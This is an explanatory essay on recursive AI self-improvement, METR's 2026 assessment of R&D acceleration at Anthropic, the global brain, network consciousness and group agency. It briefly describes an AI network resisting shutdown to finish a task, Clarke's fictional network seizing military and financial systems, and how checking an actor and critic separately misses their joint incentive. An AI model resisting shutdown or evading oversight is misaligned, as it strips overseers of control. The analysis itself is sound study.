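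The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a case for an intelligence explosion in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* He estimates that an automated researcher, working around the clock at ten times a person's speed, would do about fifty times as much work in a week. But fifty times as much thinking does not produce fifty times as many experimental results, and researchers do not know how far clever thinking can replace experiments. They have tried to estimate this from how companies divide their spending between staff and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

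Better algorithms may also depend on bigger computers. Some research suggests that past improvements helped large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues work out an extreme case in which a new algorithm is useless until somebody has enough chips, so progress stops if the supply of chips stops growing. They suggest the future might not look like this, because researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models in the expectation of having more chips every year. With a fixed supply, researchers would have looked for different algorithms.

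The supply of chips isn't fixed, either. More capable AI brings in revenue, and companies spend that revenue on more chips, which allow more capable AI. This loop can strengthen the overall feedback, though factories and power stations take longer to build than software. Politics can slow the loop further. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States. This is a mild example of the kind of defeater Chalmers considered most likely, in which people or machines could continue but do not want to.

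### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The model treats intelligence as a single number, I, and some critics doubt that such a number exists. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them, but its definitions assume that one scale can rank every person and machine. Current systems fit such a scale badly. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, another Noahpinion post, describes their abilities as "spiky" and notes that few people expected AI to threaten the jobs of mathematicians before those of truck drivers.

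Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not depend on intelligence. It assumes an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. It also assumes that improving this ability would improve others, such as skill at science or war. Chalmers calls the second assumption an open question, though he suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make an explosion interesting.

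Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the self-improvement loop to run. AI could then advance rapidly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly in work that nobody can check quickly. This makes a great difference to the fear of a hostile network, because a machine could be superhuman at shortening its own training runs and still be mediocre at dealing with people.

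Even with a single scale, the choice of units matters. Recording the logarithm of I instead of I turns the exponential column of the table above into a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Cunningham and colleagues treat it as roughly logarithmic, with each added point multiplying capability by a fixed amount. On their reading, a straight line on the index means exponential growth in capability, and a line that bends upward means growth faster than exponential.

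### What METR found at Anthropic

The nonprofit research group METR reported such a bend on November 5, 2026. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

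METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Those margins do not account for every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which is hardly a speedup, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

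METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

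The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used what he called a naive extrapolation and took the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors, may be less than a year away. He also pointed out that the acceleration is much harder to see in publicly released models, so people who follow only those could reasonably have missed it.

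A doubling of pace is not yet an explosion, and it does not prove that p is above 1. Staff and chips at the leading companies have been growing severalfold a year, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would continue without such growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In that model, progress can be fast while the number is too low for improvements to amplify themselves, and the number can pass the threshold before progress visibly speeds up. On that view, the slow years before 2025 offer little reassurance that an explosion won't happen, and the fast year since does not establish that one has begun.

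### The companies' own figures

Most other figures on AI doing AI research come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this mostly reflects how much code AI writes. In an April test of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, treat them as signs of a trend, not as measurements of how much research has sped up.

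Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. Infobae reports that in informal polls on the office chat system, some Anthropic employees put their speedup at up to twelve times in October. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because people had answered without much thought and partly because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An influential 2025 experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

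The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the companies' figures to argue the other side. In data published by OpenAI, its models working without human help succeeded 86 percent of the time on real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 percent of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole.

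On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, by contrast, Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three hours. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he admits that the comparison is not like for like. The trend could also be flat because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and as the models get better they may hand over harder ones of the same length.

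Naam also looks at Anthropic's chart of AI's role in its research, in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work and completed none of it autonomously. Anthropic emphasized the share that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, according to ratings by the company's own models. McCandlish draws much the same conclusion from METR's report as Naam does from the chart, that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

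### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare the feedback with the threshold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which implies that a given percentage increase in effort produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimated that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the capabilities index. On these figures, the loop sustains itself only if each added point raises research productivity by about 15 percent (1/6.5).

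Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below 15 percent, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

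Naam estimates a much wider gap, with the loop needing to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the disagreement could come from differences over which self-reports to believe. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting those figures into the same calculation gives roughly 2 to 4 percent a point, which would leave the loop three to seven times too weak. However, not all the respondents work at leading AI companies, so their gains may be lower than those of researchers who do.

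Both estimates are averages over a past period, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study and that it had little confidence in the conclusion.

### Whether claim 1 needs an explosion

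Claim 1 requires machines to exceed human intelligence quickly, which they could do without an intelligence explosion. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2026 they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at that rate, the post predicts that machines will be superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. People who agree that p is below 1 may therefore still accept claim 1 and disagree only about how much time is left.

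*What will more intelligence actually do for us?* claims that superintelligence has arrived, yet describes a world in which people still drive to work and employment has hardly changed. Some commentators blame slow institutions. Others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns, so that a far cleverer machine cannot accomplish much more than a clever one. Claim 1 could still be true under either explanation, but it would be much less frightening.

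## The global brain and whether a network could be conscious

Claim 2 is that connected computers can form one mind. For most of the idea's history, that mind consisted mainly of people. The idea is usually called the global brain, a single thinking system for the planet made up of people and computers joined by the internet. The writers who developed it were mostly hopeful, in large part because the brain included people.

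### From a world encyclopedia to a planetary mind

People compared society to a living body long before computers existed. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011), a history of the idea, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen recounts how the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that the whole body would die if the hands rebelled against the other organs. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worked out the comparison in detail but did not extend it to the mind. He wrote that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread among all the members of a society.

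In 1938, the year before the Second World War began, H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain". It would be an institution with a large staff who kept a permanent index of human knowledge up to date, and anyone on Earth could consult it. People would write the index, read it and do all the thinking. Wells thought it would give humanity a common purpose and lead to world peace, "dissolving human conflict into unity".

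The French Jesuit and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined something closer to a real mind. He believed that evolution had first covered the planet with life and was now covering it with a "noosphere", a worldwide network of thoughts and communication. He expected people, as its parts, to unite spiritually in "a single thinking envelope" around the Earth. The Vatican suppressed his work, and his main books appeared only after his death in 1955.

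Teilhard also proposed a law that still shapes how people talk about networks. He held that consciousness increases with complexity, and that complexity depends on the number of connections between parts. If so, a network that keeps adding connections should eventually become conscious. The German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later added a numerical argument. He said that a brain had about 10 billion neurons, that the world would soon have about 10 billion people, and that complex systems tend to reorganize themselves once they have enough parts in close enough communication. Neuroscientists then revised their count to about 100 billion neurons, so the two numbers no longer matched. Heylighen considers this reasoning wishful because none of its supporters explained how or why more communication would produce a mind.

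The biologist Gregory Stock was just as cheerful in *Metaman* (1993). Metaman is his name for a superorganism made of humanity and its machines, with people as its cells, libraries as its memory and the mass media as its consciousness. Stock expected it to overcome floods and famines. One reviewer, Patric Hedlund, cited the wars then going on in Yugoslavia and doubted that awareness would be enough to keep such a creature from destroying itself.

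Heylighen wanted to replace these metaphors with a working mechanism. In the 1990s he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would let the web learn from how people used it. Suppose thousands of gardeners go from a page about tomatoes to one about blight, and then to one about fungicides. The algorithms would strengthen those links, much as a connection between two brain cells grows stronger with use, and eventually add a direct link from tomatoes to fungicides. The web would learn from the gardeners' judgment, and Heylighen expected them to benefit.

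Heylighen also helped found a discussion group on the global brain with the American mathematician Ben Goertzel, who was developing algorithms for a global intelligent computer system. The subtitle of Goertzel's 2001 book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, includes the phrase "distributed digital consciousness". Goertzel came closer to claim 2 than the others did, since his programs were supposed to do some of the thinking. He was trying to build such a mind and plainly did not expect it to be hostile.

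### Clarke's telephone network

The best-known early story of a harmful network mind is Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* published in January 1965, according to the bibliography for Westfahl's *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018). Engineers have just linked the world's telephone systems by satellite, and a group of them discusses the strange events that follow. First, every telephone in the world rings, according to a reader who quoted the opening line in merocet's forum thread *Help me find an old sci-fi short story* (2006). The journalist John Markoff wrote that the network "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby", in a summary that appears in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*. The network takes over financial, transport and military systems, causing chaos.

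In Clarke's story the telephone system is the mind, and people are only its victims. The network is best described as indifferent rather than hostile because, like a newborn baby that breaks things, it has no idea that they matter to anybody. Indifference is enough for claim 4.

Clarke did not present the story as a forecast. In a speech to mark the telephone's centenary, *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone* (Clarke, 1977), he described science fiction as an early warning system and said that it "often exorcises" the future rather than predicting it. His expectations were close to Wells's. He believed that the railroad and the telegraph had made the United States inevitable, and that jets and satellites were now making a "United States of Earth" inevitable too. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credits the story as an inspiration.

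In the same speech, Clarke mentions a scene from a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which a group of women sit in complete silence while the computers in their handbags gossip happily with one another. He called it a nightmare he couldn't get out of his mind. The scene looks more like 2026 than the ringing telephones do, and it doesn't require the computers to form a single mind.

### Vinge's catalogue of group minds

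In a 2012 talk, Vinge returned to the idea from his 1993 essay that networks could lead to the singularity. He called computer networks plus humanity the path that was "most obviously a big win". He proposed classifying group minds as if they were new kinds of animals, "creatures that swim in the sea of modern civilization".

A group mind in this scheme can have from two members to seven billion. It can last a few seconds or ten years, and respond in microseconds or days. Its members may govern it by vote, follow a charismatic leader or use it as a commercial service, which Vinge thought was the most common arrangement. Another group may run it as a puppet. In some networks the members don't know they belong. Vinge also wanted to record how quickly a group mind recruits members and how malignant it is, by which he meant whether it is "griefing, stealing, killing, blowing things up".

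Vinge treated hostility as something that varies from one group mind to the next, like size or lifespan. This seems more sensible than giving one answer for the whole planet, as most of the other writers did. He worried most about a nationalist movement in a large country, which might take control of the policies of the government that had encouraged it. He put "Digital Gaia", his name for fine-grained distributed systems, on a separate path. Digital Gaia is probably closer to what people fear now, but the group minds he classified all had human members.

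### Why most of these writers were hopeful

Wells and Clarke were hopeful about a network partly because they worried about war and ignorance. Both thought that people fight largely because they are cut off from one another, so a network seemed like a way to prevent war. The evidence that connecting people has this effect is mixed at best. The United States had railroads and the telegraph when its Civil War began.

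Other writers found hope in biology. Some single cells that once lived separately and competed became the cooperating parts of an animal, so perhaps people would do something similar. Heylighen admits that such transitions are rare. The usual obstacle is the free rider, a member who takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. With the social scientist Donald Campbell, he suggested that a shared culture can control free riders. In a group whose members communicate closely, a free rider is usually alone and faces strong pressure to conform. Groups with more cooperative rules then do better than their rivals, and global communication lets the cooperation spread.

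The weak point is that pressure to conform supports whatever the majority already does, whether cruel or helpful. Because there is only one planet, a global brain would have no rivals, so there would be none of the competition between groups that is supposed to weed out bad rules.

Optimists mainly argued that a global brain made of people could hardly want to eliminate them all, because it would destroy itself. This gives humanity as a whole some protection, but any particular person very little. A body sheds skin cells every day, and Agrippa told his fable of society as a body to keep the plebeians subordinate. Critics on the left and right have objected to the comparison for roughly this reason.

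A network whose thinking parts are AI agents lacks even that protection. It might still need people for other things, but it would not be made of them, so Teilhard's and Stock's confidence does not automatically extend to it.

### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks belief in an emerging internet mind is mistaken and harmful. In a column for Communications of the ACM, he argues that people cannot separate what an AI system achieves from how far they have lowered their standards to make it look clever. His example is the American credit and mortgage industries, where many people trusted badly flawed algorithms.

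Lanier's second complaint is that millions of people upload their thoughts, pictures and videos without pay. If they believe that a "global supernatural brain" is speaking, they forget that the material came from them, and nobody thinks of paying them for it. He points to recording musicians and investigative journalists, who already found it harder to earn a living than before the public internet. He expects the owners of the computing clouds to do very well. He also writes that we will never know whether we have "collectively become idiots" or the supposed mind is really there.

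He is right about where the material comes from, as the secondhand science fiction on Moltbook showed. But a belief can have bad economic effects and still be true. The claim that nobody will ever know is also too strong. One way to find out is to give a system a problem whose answer nobody involved knows yet. AI systems have already solved such problems in mathematics, and people could not have produced the proofs by lowering their standards. These results show that researchers can test some claims about machine intelligence, though they don't show that the internet is a mind.

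### What it would mean for a network to wake up

People who say that a network might "wake up" may mean that it would start to act as one thing, with aims that no single part has. They may also mean that it would become conscious, so that there would be something it is like to be the network. Most people think there is something it is like to be a rabbit, but not a bowl of soup. The two meanings are easy to confuse because in the animals we know best, being awake involves both. The rest of this section is about consciousness.

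Many philosophers who think a machine could be conscious are functionalists. They define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature cry out, protect the injured part and try to avoid being injured again. To functionalists the material doesn't matter, so silicon chips or telephone exchanges organized in the right way would be in pain too.

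In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block proposed a famous counterexample to functionalism. He imagined giving each of China's billion people a two-way radio. Each person would do the job of one small part of a brain, responding to certain signals by sending others, and together they would control an artificial body. For an hour or so the nation would reproduce the functional organization of a human mind. A functionalist apparently has to conclude that the nation would have experiences of its own, in addition to those of its citizens. Block thought this was absurd and concluded that there must be more to consciousness than functional organization.

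Whether the idea is absurd depends on how much one trusts the initial reaction to it. No single person with a radio understands what the whole system is doing, but no single neuron understands anything either. People have also never encountered such a system, so it's not obvious that their first impression is reliable.

### Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further than Block and applies the idea to a real country. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014), he claims that materialists who accept some ordinary opinions should also accept that the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organized, without any immaterial soul.

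He starts with two imaginary aliens. The supersquids live in an ocean near Sirius and are as clever as people. Their brains are spread over a thousand tentacles that exchange signals by light, so they can send detached tentacles off to hunt without interrupting their thinking. The antheads look like woolly mammoths, but each has ten million tiny insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. Antheads enjoy Shakespeare, although none of their insects has heard of him, and they hold political office and make pleasant company. They think about ten times more slowly than people do.

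Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept that both kinds of alien are conscious, because they talk and behave as people do and it would be prejudice to exclude them for what is inside them. If so, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the parts can themselves be animals. Most materialists also think rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being needn't be very clever.

He then asks what the United States lacks. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. The country has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but each human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Much of what Americans see is the work of other Americans. If one in every 300 of those cells carries information from person to person, the total is 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴, the same as for the brain.

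Schwitzgebel points out that information has to serve some coordinated activity to make a mind, so a large quantity of it, such as a huge download, is not enough. He argues that information in the United States does serve such activity. The army moves around a mountain instead of crashing into it, and the country watches for asteroids, counts its population, threatens other countries and makes peace with them. He thinks the country responds to threats and opportunities at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

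### The objections

Several well-known philosophers replied to Schwitzgebel. Daniel Dennett thought that calling the United States conscious would be misleading because it is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel answers that one can use the word without guessing what enforcing an embargo feels like to a country. Fred Dretske objected that a country's beliefs and policies get their meaning from people, just as a thermometer represents the temperature only because people use it that way. But people are part of a country, unlike a thermometer, and Schwitzgebel doubts that getting meaning from one's own parts is a problem.

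Andy Clark, who writes on how minds use tools, has argued that consciousness needs very fast, synchronized signals like those inside brains. If so, a country could not be conscious, and most computer networks probably couldn't be either. Schwitzgebel replies that this requirement would also rule out an alien whose thoughts took hours to cross its planet-sized body, even if it conversed wisely.

David Chalmers suggested the objection that bears most directly on AI agents, without endorsing it. The United States may do clever things mainly because its people are clever, and only slightly because of how they are connected. If an anthead had two little people in its hump instead of insects, talking over what to do next, it would act intelligently, but it seems wrong to credit it with a third mind. A group of AI agents could be similar. Each one runs a complete language model and does most of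 its thinking alone, and the messages between them may carry little except requests and results.

Schwitzgebel replies that human brains may work in much the same way. On one popular theory, specialized systems do most of the processing and then compete to broadcast their results to the rest of the brain. He adds that although two people chatting exchange very little information, 300 million people exchange a great deal. This is a fair defense, but it makes the answer depend on how much of a group's ability comes from its connections, which nobody has measured.

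Schwitzgebel is less confident than his title suggests. He says he may have shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to explain why it isn't, or given everyone a reason to distrust grand theories of the mind, or perhaps done a little of each. The third possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because his argument relies on judgments about imaginary squids and mammoths, and those judgments are no better tested than Block's intuition about China.

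### Rules against minds inside minds

Some theorists avoid the conclusion that a country could be conscious by ruling that one conscious being cannot be made of others. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, stipulated that no creature that can feel pain has parts that can feel pain separately, because he wanted to exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". David Krueger compared a swarm of AI agents to a colony of bees with a single mind, which is very close to the case Putnam wanted to rule out, although Krueger was describing behavior, not pain.

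Block found an awkward consequence of Putnam's rule. If extremely small conscious creatures drifted into your head and each took over the work of one neuron, you would go on talking and acting exactly as before, but by the rule you would no longer be conscious. François Kammerer offered a more careful rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). It excludes a group only if its conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that Kammerer's rule may not exclude every real group of people, makes a group's consciousness depend on odd details inside its members, and looks designed to get the desired answer.

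These rules exclude a group on the grounds that its parts are conscious, so neither rule applies to a network of AI agents if those agents have no experiences of their own. Such a network would then have a better chance of being conscious than the United States has.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) includes a rule of this kind. The theory starts from experience and works back to the physical system that could support it. Any experience is specific, since seeing a red door rules out other things one might have seen. It is also unified, since nobody sees the left half of the door in one experience and the right half in another. Tononi concludes that a conscious system must carry information as a whole that its parts do not carry separately. He calls the amount of this information Φ (phi).

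The smallest useful example has two switches, A and B, each of which is on or off. Once a second, A takes B's position and B takes A's.

1. Look at the present state. If A is on and B is off, then a second ago A was off and B was on. Four earlier states were possible, and the present state leaves only one, which is two bits of information.
2. Cut the system in two. Replace the signals between A and B with random noise. From A's position, you can no longer work out where A was a second ago, and the same goes for B.
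3. Count the loss. The cut has destroyed both bits, so Φ is 2.

If the switches are rewired so that each one keeps its own position, the present state still gives two bits about the past, one from each switch. But no signals pass between the switches, so cutting between them destroys no information and Φ is zero. Tononi's theory therefore counts them as two separate things.

A larger system can be cut in many ways, and the score depends on the cut that does the least damage. Two people asleep in different rooms each have a great deal of integration inside their heads, but a cut between the heads destroys none of it, so the pair scores zero. If they wake up and talk, the pair scores slightly above zero. This is how an early version of the theory works. Later versions also measure effects on the future, and the computation grows so quickly with the number of parts that nobody can do it for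 a brain, let alone the internet.

The last step is the exclusion rule. When one integrated system lies inside another, only the system with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two people talking each have a Φ of 100 and their conversation has a Φ of 3. Under the rule, both people are conscious but the conversation isn't. Tononi defends the rule by arguing that one shouldn't assume more minds than necessary and that a mind made of two people talking seems absurd.

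Schwitzgebel finds this appeal to absurdity strange in a theory on which a photodiode, a simple light sensor, has one bit of consciousness. He also takes the rule to its limit with a hypothetical election that has so many ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. Every voter would then lose consciousness while still behaving as usual. Because the rule depends only on which level of integration is greater, a single extra ballot in the mail could cause this.

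### What the theories imply for the internet

Under integrated information theory (IIT), a conscious global brain that includes people is very unlikely. Each person's brain is far more integrated than that person's connection to everybody else, so by the theory's exclusion rule each person is conscious but the planet-wide network is not. Teilhard's spiritual union would require people to become more tightly connected to one another than the parts of their own brains are, and by the same rule they would then stop having experiences of their own.

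For a network of computers without people, the result is probably the same, but for a different reason. Φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another, and software matters only through them. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that ordinary digital computers would experience next to nothing, even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain, because their circuits are wired differently from a brain's. Linking many of them by cable is unlikely to change this. To be conscious, the whole network would have to be more integrated than any one circuit inside it, and the cables between data centers carry little data compared with the wiring on a chip.

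A functionalist would judge the internet by what it does. Most of its traffic goes from one address to another and has no effect on the rest of the network. When a cable breaks, machines send the traffic by another route, which is a simple kind of self-repair. But no part of the system keeps a picture of the whole internet and uses it to decide what the whole should do next. On most functionalist theories, the internet as a whole is therefore not conscious now, though a functionalist who counts its human users as part of it could use most of Schwitzgebel's argument that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true.

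The two approaches also disagree about whether new software could make a network conscious. Suppose an update made a million connected AI agents broadcast their most important findings to one another, and let the group monitor its own condition and plan accordingly. Some functionalists think this could make an unconscious network conscious, while Tononi thinks it would make almost no difference if the chips stayed the same. No experiment has settled which of them is right, so any confident claim that a network is conscious, or that it never could be, relies on a disputed theory.

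### Consciousness and danger

Part of Schwitzgebel's evidence that the United States is conscious is that it pursues goals and protects itself. Those properties would also make a network dangerous, which helps explain why people treat whether a network is conscious and whether it is dangerous as one question. But a network could be dangerous without being conscious, or the reverse.

Even if somebody could measure Φ for the telephone network in Clarke's story and found that it was zero, the banks, trains and missiles would still be out of human control. An engineer trying to stop the network would want to know what it was likely to do next and how to cut it off, and the measurement wouldn't help with either.

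A conscious thing can also be entirely harmless. If Tononi is right, even a photodiode has a tiny amount of experience. A network might have a rich inner life but no means of acting on the world, or no wish to. Consciousness could still affect behavior, for instance if a network that could suffer tried to avoid being shut down. But a network with no feelings might also resist shutdown because its task was unfinished, and its operators would face the same problem.

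Consciousness would clearly matter to what people owe the network. Schwitzgebel wonders whether ExxonMobil would have rights if it turned out to be conscious, and says he doesn't know. The same uncertainty could make people hesitate to switch off a network that seemed to be in distress. They would only have to believe it was conscious, and Lanier's column is a reminder of how easily people talk themselves into such beliefs.

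## When many machines count as one agent

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for when a group acts as a single agent. Such a test lets people examine claim 2, that connected computers can form one mind, without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

People talk about some groups as agents but not others. A newspaper may report that Norway wants a higher price for its gas, or that a supermarket chain plans to move into frozen food. People do not usually describe a bus queue as wanting anything, even though everyone in it wants the same bus.

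### Three conditions for agency

The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents, over and above the people in them. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they set a fairly modest standard for agency, with three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, which depict how things are. It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, which specify how things should be. It can also process the two together and act on them when the world doesn't match what it wants.

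A robot vacuum cleaner arguably qualifies as an agent. It keeps a map of the apartment, aims for a clean floor, and drives to wherever the dirt is. A company is far more complex. Its accounts and sales reports represent the world, its board sets targets, and its staff cut prices or close shops when results fall short. A bus queue doesn't qualify, because it keeps no records and never acts as a unit. The conditions don't require a living body or feelings, so a group of AI agents could meet them too.

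### The discursive dilemma

A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does, and an agent that accepts contradictory claims cannot sensibly act on them. Suppose three AI agents manage a town's flood defenses and decide everything by majority vote. The town needs to evacuate only if the river will rise above the wall and the pumps will fail.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
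| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

B expects the river to rise but trusts the pumps. C expects the river to stay low but distrusts the pumps. Each agent's views are consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q".

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes the discursive dilemma as a general version of the "doctrinal paradox", which legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A majority of the judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, yet a majority may also find that the defendant owes nothing.

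Every solution overrules a majority on at least one question. If the group votes only on P and Q and deduces the rest, it evacuates the town against the judgment of two of its three members. If it sticks with the vote against evacuating, it has to give up P or Q, even though a majority supports each. It could also let A decide everything, but then the group's views would just be A's.

The problem can be fairly common. If each member is equally likely to accept or reject each claim, and the judgments are independent, a group of three contradicts itself in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of judgments, or about 9 percent of the time. For a very large group, the figure approaches 25 percent. Real members share evidence and influence one another, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

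Pettit argues that any group with purposes will run into the dilemma and has to impose reason on itself as a group. This is difficult partly because groups decide things at different times. The agents may vote on P on Monday and Q on Tuesday. When somebody asks about evacuation on Wednesday, the group is already committed to an answer that most of its members reject.

Suppose there is a third claim, R, and the town should evacuate if and only if P, Q and R are all true. Each of the three agents rejects a different claim, so every claim passes by two votes to one. A group that acts on those votes evacuates the town, although all three members think it shouldn't. A voting rule alone can therefore lead a group to do something that none of its members favors, with no hidden will behind the decision. That makes it easier to see how a network could have views of its own, though a needless evacuation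 is very different from a plan to harm people.

### A test that uses prediction

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior. This test depends only on what the group does, not on what it believes or how it reaches its beliefs. They worry that simple AI systems might accidentally combine into a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of the systems has alone.

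To make this exact, they compare two causal models of the same group. The detailed model contains every member as a separate decision-maker, and the simple model replaces some or all of them with a single one. A causal model does more than summarize past behavior, because it also predicts what would happen if somebody changed something, such as a price or a rule. The simple model is valid if it passes this test for every change y that it covers:

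simplify(detailed model after y) = simple model after the translated y

Changing the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same prediction as translating the change into the simple model and running that instead.

Most of the difficulty is in predicting the effects of changes. A neighbor who has seen a family eat at seven every evening can predict when they will eat tomorrow without knowing what they want. But to predict what they will do when the oven breaks, the neighbor needs to know whether they care more about a hot meal or about eating on time.

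The simple model must also include a decision-maker that pursues a goal. In the main version of the theory, pursuing a goal means picking an option that serves it at least as well as any other, whatever the rest of the model is like. Game theorists call such a choice a best response.

### The actor and the critic

Their main example is a pair of programs common in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. One program, the actor, chooses an action, which affects the state of the world, and that state determines the reward. The other program, the critic, predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, and the critic's score depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so neither program has the reward itself as its goal.

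Suppose a warehouse robot with this design can turn left or right. Turning left leads to a full shelf 30 percent of the time, and turning right does so 80 percent of the time. The robot earns a reward with probability 0.9 at a full shelf and 0.2 at an empty one.

1. The critic works out the chance of a reward. For left it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and for right it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.
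2. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, so the robot turns right.
3. The owner now swaps the rewards, so that empty shelves earn one with probability 0.9 and full shelves with probability 0.2. The critic's predictions become 0.69 for left and 0.34 for right, and the robot turns left.

A single program that tried to maximize the reward would also have turned right before the swap and left after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two programs behave like this single program for any such probabilities, so by their test the two together are an agent whose goal is the reward.

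Together, the actor and the critic have an incentive to influence the state of the world, because that is how they get the reward. Yet a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither program has any such incentive. The proof resolves this discrepancy. A safety inspector who checked the two programs one at a time could miss the incentive.

Claim 2 is therefore true in a minimal sense, because two connected programs can form one agent. But engineers connected this pair on purpose and chose the reward. The single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it cannot predict what happens if somebody tampers with the critic's predictions. It also describes the pair only after both programs have finished adjusting. While the critic is still learning about the swapped rewards, the robot may keep turning right.

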